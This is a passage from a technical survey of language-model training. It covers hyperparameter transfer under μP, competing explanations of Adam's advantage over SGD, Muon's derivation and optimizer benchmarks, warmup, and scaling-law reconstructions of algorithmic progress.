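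Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out how quickly the best setting must settle for transfer to pay off. Suppose the loss approaches its limit as $n^{-a}$ and the best setting approaches its own limit as $n^{-b}$. Near its lowest point, the curve of loss against the setting is roughly a parabola, so a setting that is off by $n^{-b}$ costs about $n^{-2b}$ in loss. Transfer beats tuning the large network directly when

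$$2b>a$$

They proved that regression on random features, a simple model, meets this condition when the setting is the strength of regularization. But μP doesn't guarantee it. When they trained two-layer networks to tell whether a point in 64 dimensions lies inside a ball, the best learning rate was still changing at widths in the thousands, and it settled too slowly for transfer to help. On another artificial task, the best rate jumped at width 8,192, so a rate tuned on a narrower network would have been a bad choice.

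The best learning rate carried over much better in language models. In a four-layer transformer trained with Adam, it was essentially the same at widths 128 and 2,048, although the avoidable part of the loss fell about fourfold over that range. To find out why, Ghosh and colleagues split the reduction in loss at each training step by direction. About 60 directions in each weight matrix accounted for most of the reduction. Progress along them was nearly the same at every width and largely determined the best learning rate. Progress along the remaining directions improved with width but depended only weakly on the learning rate.

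This evidence is qualitative, as Ghosh and colleagues say, because measuring $a$ and $b$ in a realistic model would take too much compute. One check did support the explanation. Muon spread progress over many more directions, which implies that transfer should be worse, and it was. At large widths, the learning rate tuned at width 128 performed clearly worse than the best one.

### Finite networks as approximations of infinite ones

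Most of this work rests on what Simon and colleagues call the *Discretization Hypothesis*, the belief that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather model on a grid approximates continuous air. A finer grid reduces the error but takes more computation. Likewise, keeping a network's width and depth finite should save computation but generally make the result worse.

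Simon and colleagues say that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it. They say it would be refuted if being finite gave networks a general benefit that no other change to the recipe could provide. Suppose narrow networks did better on new data because they memorize less. That would count against the hypothesis only if no amount of regularization gave wide networks the same advantage.

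The most direct support comes from *Tensor Programs V*, where widening a four-layer GPT-3-style model from a width of 256 to 32,768 under μP almost never made it worse at any point in training. But results like these are weak evidence of how close a practical network is to its limit. In the ball experiment, the limit seems to exist, but networks with thousands of neurons per layer were still too far from it for their best learning rate to be a reliable guide.

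It is also unclear which infinite network a finite one should be compared with. Width can grow while the batch size stays fixed, as in the derivation of μP, or along with the batch size and the amount of data, as in practice. For depth, Simon and colleagues describe two limits. With a branch exponent of 1, the signal changes smoothly from layer to layer, and with 1/2 it changes randomly. They consider it an open question which limit matters more, though experiments by Dey and colleagues favor the smooth one. If theorists can choose the limit after seeing which one fits, the hypothesis becomes harder to refute.

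### Prediction and use

The width rule does well on the prediction test. Its exponent comes from a short derivation with no adjustable constants. Everett and colleagues checked it over a 128-fold range of width, and in the three parameterizations that transferred well, the best base rate drifted by only 10 to 25% after they applied the rule. The rule predicts only how the learning rate changes with width, so someone still has to measure the rate itself on a small network. Kosson and colleagues' results also show that a correct prediction can come from a derivation whose main assumption fails for most of training. The depth rule does less well on the test, because theory allowed more than one exponent and researchers needed experiments to choose between them.

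*Quick Paper Review* objects that people could have found such rules by experiment. For a single learning rate, that is largely true. Suppose someone measures the best rate at widths up to 1,024 and fits an exponent of −0.9 when the true exponent is −1. At width 16,384, the predicted rate would be 32% too high, which is often harmless. Researchers already fit formulas for the best learning rate, batch size and weight decay, as *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) describes.

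Theory helps more in choosing what to fit. A single learning rate fitted to the whole network is a compromise between layers that need different rules, and the fit doesn't reveal the mismatch. In the 26.8-billion-weight models, switching to separate rules lowered the loss by 0.05 with the standard parameterization and 0.08 with μP. Searching for those rules by experiment would have meant varying several exponents at once, at many network sizes.

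The clearest evidence of practical use is from 2022, when tuning took only 7% as much compute as the final run for a model that would otherwise have required too much compute to tune at all. Kosson and colleagues also list several openly documented language models whose builders used variants of μP. But Hayou notes that experience has been mixed. Builders who adopt the width rule still have to set weight decay and training length largely by fitting. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), recent research finds that the benefit of μP appears mainly early in training and that longer runs require adjusting the weight decay.

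## Why some optimizers work better than others: explanations and benchmarks

Rules for carrying settings to larger networks apply to an optimizer that has already been chosen. Most language model developers use AdamW, some have recently switched to Muon, and hardly any use plain gradient descent. Researchers have several explanations for this ranking, and in the last two years they have tested both the explanations and the ranking.

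### Three update rules

*Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) is gradient descent on one batch at a time, usually with *momentum*, a fading sum of past gradients:

$$m_t=\beta m_{t-1}+g_t,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,m_t$$

Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the root of the second. AdamW adds weight decay, with coefficient $\lambda$:

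$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}+\lambda\theta_t\right)$$

The hats mark averages that have been corrected for starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adam does this for each weight separately.

Muon works on a whole weight matrix $W$ with gradient $G_t$. It adds up momentum, finds the singular value decomposition of the result, and sets every singular value to 1:

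$$M_t=\beta M_{t-1}+G_t=U\Sigma V^{T},\qquad W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,UV^{T}$$

Practitioners normally apply Muon only to the matrices inside the transformer blocks and use Adam for the token embeddings, the output layer and the normalization scales.

Take the first step of training, without weight decay. Apart from the factor $-\eta$, these are the updates for two gradients:

| Gradient | SGD | Adam | Muon |
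| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ |
| $\begin{pmatrix}5.05&4.95\\4.95&5.05\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}5.05&4.95\\4.95&5.05\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ |

For the gradient diag(10, 0.1), SGD moves 100 times as far in one direction as in the other. Adam divides each nonzero entry by its own size and leaves the zeros alone, so it returns the identity matrix, as Muon does. They agree only because each singular direction here corresponds to a single weight. The second gradient has the same singular values, 10 and 0.1, but its singular directions are turned by 45 degrees. Adam's update now has singular values 2 and 0, so it doesn't move in the weak direction at all,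 while Muon still moves equally far in both.

An exact decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates it with matrix multiplications. It divides the matrix by its overall size and then applies a polynomial five times. Each application changes every singular value $s$ to $as+bs^3+cs^5$ without changing the directions. In the example, the singular values start at 1 and 0.01, and with the usual coefficients both end near 0.70.

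### Muon as steepest descent

Suppose an optimizer picks the update $D$ that gives the largest drop in loss predicted by the gradient $G$, among all updates up to a certain size. This means minimizing $\langle G,D\rangle$, the sum of the products of matching entries, subject to $\|D\|\le1$. The solution depends on how we measure size. *Mousse* (2026) explains that limiting the ordinary length of the update matrix, treated as a list of numbers, gives SGD, while limiting its largest single entry gives something close to Adam. Limiting the *spectral norm*, the largest singular value, gives Muon.

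The spectral norm is a natural choice for a weight matrix because it is the most that the update can stretch any input vector. Limiting it therefore limits how much one step can change the layer's output. The derivation, which *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) sets out in full, is short. Write $G$ in terms of its singular values $\sigma_k$ and singular vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$:

$$\langle G,D\rangle=\sum_k\sigma_k\,u_k^{T}Dv_k\;\ge\;-\sum_k\sigma_k$$

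The inequality holds because $u_k$ and $v_k$ have length 1 and $D$ cannot lengthen any vector, so each $u_k^{T}Dv_k$ is at least −1. The choice $D=-UV^{T}$ makes every one of them exactly −1 and reaches the bound. Since the spectral norm limits each direction separately, a full step in the strong direction does not require a smaller step in the weak one. The derivation also multiplies the step by $\sum_k\sigma_k$, a factor that Muon drops.

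### Explanations of Adam's advantage

Adam mostly follows the sign of each gradient and ignores its size, as in the derivation of μP's width rule. Early explanations held that this helps by limiting the effect of noise, because batches of text sometimes produce extremely large gradients. In 2023 Frederik Kunstner and colleagues removed the noise by computing each gradient on the full dataset, and Adam's advantage grew (recounted in *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025). Kunstner's group also found that sign descent with momentum behaves much like Adam. This suggests that following the sign is the part of Adam that matters, but doesn't explain why it helps.

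Kunstner and others proposed in 2024 that rare words explain Adam's advantage over SGD. A few words make up much of any text, while most of the vocabulary is rare. The useful gradient for a word's weights is roughly proportional to how often the word occurs, so under SGD the weights for a word that makes up one token in 10,000 are trained about 100 times more slowly than those for a word that makes up one in 100. Updating by the sign of the gradient removes this dependence on frequency. In their experiments, SGD made slow progress on rare words. Adam also outperformed SGD on other tasks when some classes were much rarer than others, but this advantage disappeared when the classes were balanced.

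A third explanation is that Adam handles uneven curvature better than SGD. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) reports that the curvature of the loss differs greatly between blocks of weights in transformers but is similar across blocks in convolutional networks. SGD uses one learning rate for all weights, so the block with the sharpest curvature limits the learning rate for the others. For a quadratic loss, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows with the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature in the whole network. The number Adam needs grows with the largest such ratio within any one block. If one block has curvatures from 1 to 10 and another from 100 to 1,000, the ratio is 1,000 for gradient descent and 10 for Adam.

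These explanations could all be partly right. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, tested them together, tuning the learning rate and momentum of both optimizers in every setting. They trained a transformer on the human genome one letter at a time, which gives a vocabulary of five, with the four bases about equally common. SGD's final loss was still about 11% higher than Adam's, so imbalance was not necessary for a gap. It was not sufficient either. When they repeated an earlier experiment on images with many rare classes, using a more modern network with gradient clipping cut the gap in loss from 0.183 to 0.012.

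An image transformer is also a counterexample to the curvature explanation. It has the same mixture of dissimilar blocks, yet SGD reached a loss about 12% lower than Adam's on a large image collection. On the same images, SGD had a 13% advantage over Adam with a ResNet-50. Giving the network layer normalization, a smoother activation function and a type of convolution that needs less computation turned this into a 12% advantage for Adam.

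For language models, Zhang and colleagues located most of the gap by using Adam for some layers and SGD for the rest. The model had 50 million weights:

| Layers trained with Adam | Training loss above full Adam |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.312 |
| Normalization | 0.279 |
| Token table | 0.208 |
| Output layer | 0.097 |
| All three | 0.036 |

The output layer and the token table have separate weights for each word, so the result fits the rare-word explanation fairly well for ordinary text, even though that explanation fails elsewhere.

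### SGD with very small batches

Most of these comparisons used large batches. Srećković and colleagues looked for conditions under which SGD works. They trained a language model with 160 million weights on 1.3 billion tokens, using batches of 64, 256 and 1,024 short passages. With 64 passages, well-tuned SGD with momentum matched Adam, but it fell further behind as the batch size grew. In a longer run of a model with a billion weights and 16 passages per batch, SGD outperformed Adam.

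In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.3-billion-weight model using SGD without momentum and with one passage per batch. It matched an AdamW baseline, but the comparison favored SGD because they tried four learning rates for SGD and used published settings for AdamW. When they tuned the learning rate of every optimizer on a 124-million-weight model, SGD did slightly worse.

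They also found why others had seen Adam perform poorly with small batches. At $\beta_2=0.95$, a gradient loses half its influence on Adam's running average of squared gradients after about 13 steps. Those steps cover about 7,000 passages with 512 passages per batch, but only 13 with one passage per batch, which makes the average very noisy. Raising $\beta_2$ to 0.9999 brings the span back to about 7,000 passages, and Adam then works well with any batch size.

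The rare-word explanation does not predict any of this, since rare words are just as rare in small batches. When Srećković and colleagues broke the loss down by word frequency, SGD's extra trouble with rare words appeared at the large batch size but not at the small one. The curvature explanation has the same weakness, because the curvature at the start of training doesn't depend on batch size.

Sign descent does depend on it. Suppose the gradient of one weight has true value $\mu$ and each example adds random noise of size $\sigma$. With $B$ examples in the batch, the average sign of the measured gradient is

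$$\text{erf}\left(\sqrt{\frac{B}{2}}\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

If $\mu$ is 1% of $\sigma$, a single example gives the right sign only 50.4% of the time, and the average sign is 0.008. The average sign rises to 0.08 with 100 examples and 0.68 with 10,000. Until the average sign levels off, a batch 100 times as large gives sign descent ten times as much progress per step. SGD's average step is the gradient, whatever the batch size. With a fixed amount of data, a batch 100 times as large allows only a hundredth as many steps, so at a fixed learning rate SGD covers a hundredth of the distance and sign descent covers a tenth. SGD can make up for this with a higher learning rate, but only until it reaches the limit of stability.

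This account treats Adam as sign descent, but it explains the direction of the effect without assuming anything about words or transformers. Zhang and colleagues found the same trend with images, molecules and DNA. In most settings SGD did better with small batches and Adam with large ones, but the crossover came at very different batch sizes. Adam did better on the genome model even at a batch size of one, while SGD still did better on the ResNet-50 at 65,536. Their mathematical model allows for all three patterns, but they matched each network to a pattern based on which optimizer had done better, so the model has not yet predicted a crossover.

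Adam is therefore not essential for training a transformer on text, but training in a practical number of steps does require Adam or a substitute such as sign descent with momentum. The billion-weight run took 850,000 steps and five days on one GPU. With batches of the same size, Olmo 3's main training stage would need about 360 million steps, which would take nearly six years at the same pace. Developers use large batches to spread the work over thousands of chips, and SGD gains little from large batches. Adam is also easier to tune, which matters a lot when a training run is too expensive to repeat.

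### What warmup does

Researchers have explained warmup in almost as many ways as Adam. They have credited it with reducing noise in Adam's early averages, compensating for where normalization layers are placed, and keeping the first updates small. None of these seems to be the whole reason. In 2024, for example, Atli Kosson and others limited the size of the updates directly, which reduced the need for warmup but did not eliminate it.

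*Why Do We Need Warm-up?* starts from the curvature of the loss, which often falls during the first part of training before it begins its long rise to the edge of stability. The network with two weights shows both phases. If the weights are equal, their product is $u$ and the target is $s$, the sharpness is

$$s-u\quad\text{while }u<\tfrac{s}{2},\qquad\text{and then}\qquad 3u-s$$

The curvature falls from $s$ to $s/2$ until the network is half trained, then rises to $2s$. This example alone cannot justify warmup, because a learning rate low enough for the end of training is also low enough for the start. But large networks can start with much higher curvature, especially if their initial weights shrink with depth, as they do in many transformers.

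The paper proposes that early curvature stays below a straight-line function of the loss:

$$\text{sharpness}\;\le\;H_0+H_1\,(\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^{*})$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{*}$ is the lowest possible loss and $H_0$ and $H_1$ are constants. Estimates from language models with 70 to 410 million weights followed such a line for much of early training. Since the highest stable learning rate is inversely proportional to the sharpness, it can rise as the loss falls. A fixed rate has to be low enough for the worst curvature, which makes it needlessly slow later on.

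This leads to a schedule that multiplies the planned learning rate by $C/\mathcal{L}$ while the loss is above a threshold $C$. A model that guesses among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8, so with $C=4$ training starts at 37% of the planned rate and reaches the full rate when the loss falls to 4. In tests on language models and an image transformer, the schedule worked as well as linear warmup and better than no warmup. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the schedule came from the theory and has a different shape from linear warmup. It doesn't reduce tuning, though, because practitioners have to choose $C$ instead of the warmup length. The theorems cover gradient descent, whereas the language-model tests used Adam and AdamW.

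On this view, warmup is needed only when the curvature starts high, which would explain why a better initialization can replace it.

### Benchmarks under fair tuning

The inventors of new optimizers have often reported that theirs trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that the AdamW baselines were badly tuned. Many inventors had borrowed their settings from the GPT-3 recipe, and for a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. (The same recipe supplied the AdamW baseline for the 1.3-billion-weight comparison with SGD.)

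Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, with 20 to 160 tokens per weight. For models of up to about half a billion weights, they varied one setting at a time until no change improved the loss. No optimizer achieved a speedup over AdamW of more than 1.4, measured as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach the same loss divided by the amount the new optimizer used.

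The best optimizers all treated weights as matrices. They included Muon and SOAP, which runs Adam in a rotated coordinate system computed from past gradients. Their advantage shrank from about 1.4 times at 0.1 billion weights to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion, where it no longer improved scores on question-answering and similar tests. A formula fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights, though this extrapolates a small difference a long way.

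Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models and got a different ranking. At 720 million weights, the best optimizers were AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower momentum to AdamW, and MARS, which corrects gradients to reduce their noise. Sign-based optimizers did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens and much better with 131,000, as the calculation for sign descent implies. Muon improved a great deal when they applied weight decay to all the weights.

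Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to batch size and tuning. Small batches produce noisy gradients, which favor optimizers that average out the noise, and Semenov and colleagues did much of their tuning with small batches. For their larger models, they used lower learning rates carried over from smaller models.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, attribute the shrinking advantage to settings that did not transfer well to larger models. They tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million weights. For larger models, they scaled the learning rate by the rules of μP and the weight decay in inverse proportion to width. Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer, Shampoo, then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models of up to 1.4 billion weights. The advantage quickly disappeared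 when they kept the small model's settings unchanged.

| | Largest model | Tokens per batch | Settings for the largest model | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wen and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 400,000 or more | formula fitted to smaller models | Muon's speedup falls to 1.1 |
| Semenov and colleagues | 720 million | 16,000 to 2 million | search guided by smaller models | AdEMAMix and MARS lead |
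| Qiu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 131,000 | μP and a weight decay rule | Muon's speedup stays near 1.4 |

Comparisons between optimizers are fragile because loss falls so slowly with compute. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, as in some estimates, a 40% increase in compute lowers loss by only about 2%. The difference between a speedup of 1.1 and one of 1.4 is then about 1.2% of the loss, and a poor learning rate could easily raise the loss by that much.

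Qiu and colleagues checked this more thoroughly. They doubled and halved the learning rate and weight decay of their larger models for every optimizer and found no better settings. Wen's group repeated the full search at 1.2 billion weights only for AdamW, so their Muon settings may have been less well tuned. But the two studies also differed in batch size and data, and nobody has rerun Wen's largest comparison with Qiu's rules.

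Muon's learning rate may not transfer easily between model sizes either. In *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026), the best learning rates for both Muon and AdamW fell by more than half as models grew from 124 million to 760 million weights. Developers have since trained far larger models with Muon, but a successful run doesn't show how AdamW would have performed on the same model.

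### Whether the spectral norm is the reason

If Muon works because it is steepest descent under the spectral norm, the equal singular values of its updates should matter. Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues tested this in *Muon is Not That Special* (2026) by keeping the gradient's singular directions and changing its singular values. Their optimizer, Kaon, replaces the values with effectively random numbers, so diag(10, 0.1) might become diag(0.3, 0.9) at one step and something else at the next. Kaon did about as well as Muon on small GPT-2-style models.

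The experiment shows that each step can be very inexact, but treating directions equally could still matter over many steps. If the random numbers have the same average in every direction, Kaon's average update is Muon's update multiplied by a constant.

Another of their optimizers, Freon, is harder to reconcile with the derivation. It raises each singular value to the power $1-2c$, which gives SGD at $c=0$ and Muon at $c=1/2$. Values of $c$ around 2/3 did as well as Muon. At $c=2/3$, diag(10, 0.1) becomes roughly diag(0.46, 2.15), so the weakest direction gets the largest step. Shumaylov and colleagues proved that steepest descent never reverses the order in this way under any norm that depends only on singular values, such as the spectral norm. Removing the largest singular values from SGD's update also helped, but not enough to match Muon.

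One proposed explanation is that Muon's advantage comes from a steady step size. In a simplified, solvable model, gradient descent beat Muon if it used the best possible learning rate at each step, but that rate fluctuated widely. Muon's best rate was almost constant, so an ordinary schedule could stay close to it. The simplified model did not describe the GPT-2 used in the experiments well, so the evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence against the older one.

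*Spectral Allocation* (2026) points out that the derivation uses only the slope of the loss and ignores its curvature. It cites another 2026 study that traces Muon's advantage to spreading the update over directions of high and low curvature. Researchers also disagree on how to improve Muon. *Muon$^p$* (2026) argues that for some applications Muon should keep part of the difference between strong and weak directions, whereas Freon did well by reversing that difference.

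### Did theory produce Muon?

The derivation came before the optimizer. According to the histories in *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) and *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026), David Carlson and colleagues proposed steepest descent under the spectral norm in 2015 and tried it on several kinds of neural network. An optimizer from 2022, Orthogonal-SGDM, added momentum. Shampoo arrived at nearly the same update in 2018 by another route. It multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices built from past gradients, and if it uses only the current one, the singular values cancel:

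$$(GG^{T})^{-1/4}\,G\,(G^{T}G)^{-1/4}=U\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,V^{T}=UV^{T}$$

Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse pointed this out in 2024 and connected it to the spectral norm. Later that year they co-authored Muon, a project led by Keller Jordan. Muon made two practical changes. It averages the gradients before equalizing the singular values, whereas Orthogonal-SGDM averaged them afterward, and it uses a polynomial that runs fast on GPUs.

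Muon thus does better on the design test than most ingredients, since theorists wrote down its central step first and it beats well-tuned AdamW, though only by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4. The result is weakened by the experiments with Freon, which suggest that the theory led to a good update without correctly explaining why it is good. It is also weakened because theorists have proposed many other optimizers, and some did not perform as claimed. For example, Wen and colleagues found that Sophia, which approximates Newton's method and was claimed to give a twofold speedup, gave no significant speedup over AdamW on models with fewer than half a billion weights.

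Another optimizer designed from the same derivation would be stronger evidence. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) constrains the spectral norm of the weights as well as the updates. It reports a lower loss than Muon's and a best learning rate that stays stable as models grow. Like the claimed twofold speedups, though, this comparison comes from the inventors of the optimizer being tested.

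## Comparing whole recipes: which changes mattered and which were interchangeable

Switching from AdamW to Muon cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 1.4 at most, while estimates of the reduction from changes to the training recipe as a whole run into the thousands. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used test results from over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Hans Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this amounts to a 22,000-fold reduction over the whole period. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they tried to find out which ingredients produced it.

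### Scaling laws and compute-equivalent gain

Comparing recipes at different sizes requires a scaling law, a fitted formula that links loss to the size of the model and the amount of data. The usual one comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 work on a language model called Chinchilla:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives both the original constants and other researchers' later corrections. The corrected values are $E=1.817$, $A=482$, $B=2085$, $\alpha=0.348$ and $\beta=0.366$.

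Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so with a fixed amount of compute $C$ a larger model has to make do with less text. Minimizing the loss under that constraint gives

$$N^*\propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)},\qquad L^*-E\propto C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

With the corrected constants, the exponents are 0.51 for model size and 0.18 for the loss. For Chinchilla's budget of 5.9 × 10²³ operations, the formula gives an optimum of 73 billion weights and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per weight.

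If builders always divide their compute in the best way, the loss depends on compute alone, as $L-E=aC^{-s}$. The compute-equivalent gain of a new recipe is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same loss. Suppose the old recipe has constants $a_1$ and $s_1$, the new one has $a_2$ and $s_2$, and the new run uses compute $C$. Setting the losses equal gives

$$\text{gain}=\left(\frac{a_1}{a_2}\right)^{1/s_1}C^{\,s_2/s_1-1}$$

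If the two exponents are equal, $C$ drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new recipe has a larger exponent, the gain grows with $C$.

Gundlach's group fitted such curves to transformers and to the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard language model before the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Its fit was $39.7\,C^{-0.067}$, and the fit for an early style of transformer was $74.9\,C^{-0.089}$. The table sets the growing gain that follows from these fits beside a constant gain of 2:

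| Compute of the new run | Old recipe needs, with a constant gain of 2 | LSTM needs, to match the transformer | Transformer's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 62 |
| 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10²² | 280 |
| 10²² | 2 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 |

A researcher who compared the two only at 10¹⁶ operations would measure a gain of 14 and could not know the results in the other rows.

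### How the Kaplan rule went wrong

A recipe also includes how to divide compute between model size and training data, and for about two years builders followed a poor rule. Jared Kaplan and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$, where $C$ is compute. Under this rule, a builder with 100 times the compute should make the model 29 times larger but use only 3.5 times as much text. The rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann's group found an exponent of 0.50, which means the same builder should make the model ten times larger and use ten times as much text.

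At Chinchilla's budget, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 810 billion weights, trained on 120 billion tokens. Such a model would reach a loss of 2.04 instead of 1.97, according to the corrected formula. The difference matters because a builder who balanced model and data correctly could reach 2.04 with less than a sixth of the compute.

Hoffmann's group suspected the learning-rate schedule, because Kaplan's had not matched the decay to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this with over 900 training runs on models of 5 to 901 million weights. They reproduced Kaplan's setup and then corrected one thing after another:

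| Setup | Exponent for model size |
| --- | --- |
| Kaplan's setup | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and Adam's $\beta_2$ for each size, with no decay | 0.50 |

Every large correction concerns how small models were measured or trained. The output layer makes up about 10% of the compute in the largest models and 90% in the smallest, so leaving it out greatly understates the compute small models use. Kaplan's warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens at every size, which was longer than the compute-optimal training run for the smallest models. His batches were also so large that small models got only a few hundred updates. The learning-rate decay that Hoffmann's group blamed barely matters here, since the exponent in the last row is 0.50 without any decay.

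Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. They took the Chinchilla formula, left the token table out of the weight count as Kaplan had, and simulated models in Kaplan's range of sizes. Fitting a power law to the results gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They therefore attribute most of the error to the counting, whereas Porian and colleagues also blame warmup and tuning. They differ partly because Pearce and Song explain Kaplan's exponent of 0.73, which he had already corrected for batch size, while Porian and colleagues explain his raw exponent of 0.88.

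The episode shows that a scaling law describes a whole recipe, so changing the warmup can change the exponent, and with it the recommended size of a model a thousand times larger. A law's predictions also depend on which runs it was fitted to. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted laws to models that all had the same number of tokens per weight and used them to predict models with other ratios. Chinchilla's formula explained 78% of the variation in loss on average, and Kaplan's explained 50%. *Skaling* (2026) improves the formula itself by combining Kaplan's way of linking model size and data with Chinchilla's exponents. In one large collection of runs, this cut the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two-thirds.

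### Where ten years of gains came from

Ho and colleagues assume that each year of progress multiplies the effective size of the model and the dataset by a fixed factor, so the gain depends on the date and not on the compute. But newer models tend to be larger, which makes it hard to tell a recipe that helps equally at every scale from one whose advantage grows with scale. They also tried versions in which the exponents could change, and these predicted held-out results about as well as their main version.

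Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations on a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, changing one ingredient at a time and measuring the compute needed to bring the loss down to 5.3. A model with that loss is very weak and typically gives the right token a probability of about 0.5%.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
| --- | --- |
| RMSNorm before the branch instead of after the skip connection | 1.87 |
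| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU | 1.17 |
| Newer instead of older learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

(A position encoding gives attention information about the order of the tokens.)

All the tested changes together, including the move from LSTM to transformer, gave the 7.9-fold gain mentioned at the start. Multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7, so the gains overlap. They also overlap within the transformer, where undoing four changes at once should have reduced the gain by a factor of 3.55 but reduced it by only 1.33. An old ingredient does more harm in a recipe tuned around its replacement than it did among ingredients of its own time. The amount of overlap is uncertain, though, because the 1.33 comes from fitted curves, and making the same comparison with individual training runs gives 2.7.

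Some ingredients were too hard to test at this scale, so the researchers used estimates from other work: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, up to 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better tokenizers. These bring the total to 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

They then looked for gains that grow with compute, by training transformers of 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million. The modern transformer had an exponent of 0.093. The older style, with the same four ingredients reverted, had 0.089, and the LSTM 0.067. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the gains are:

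| Change | Gain in 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| LSTM to transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Everything else, mostly mixture of experts | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

Because gains multiply, each one's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. The first two rows account for 88% by this measure, and the move to transformers alone accounts for 72%. The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5.

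### How far to trust the reconstruction

The largest of these runs used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, by the usual estimate, so the 2023 figures extrapolate by a factor of about 60,000. Small errors in the exponents therefore change the results greatly. When Gundlach's group changed the gap between the transformer's exponent and the LSTM's by 25% in either direction, keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ operations as measured, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The architecture and the balance of model and data still accounted for most of it, so that finding is more secure than any particular total.

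The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. The group tuned learning rates for both architectures, but many researchers had spent years learning how to scale transformers, and hardly anyone had done so for LSTMs. The Kaplan episode shows how much poor settings at small sizes can shift an exponent. The Chinchilla row has a different weakness. It assumes that builders followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, but for many models, outsiders don't know how the builders chose the size.

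Even the gains that the group treats as constant may vary with compute. The exponents of the modern and older transformers differ by only 0.004, but taken literally, the two fits imply a gain that rises from 1.1 at 10¹⁶ operations to 2.0 at 10²². That is small next to 352 but larger than the effects of most single ablations.

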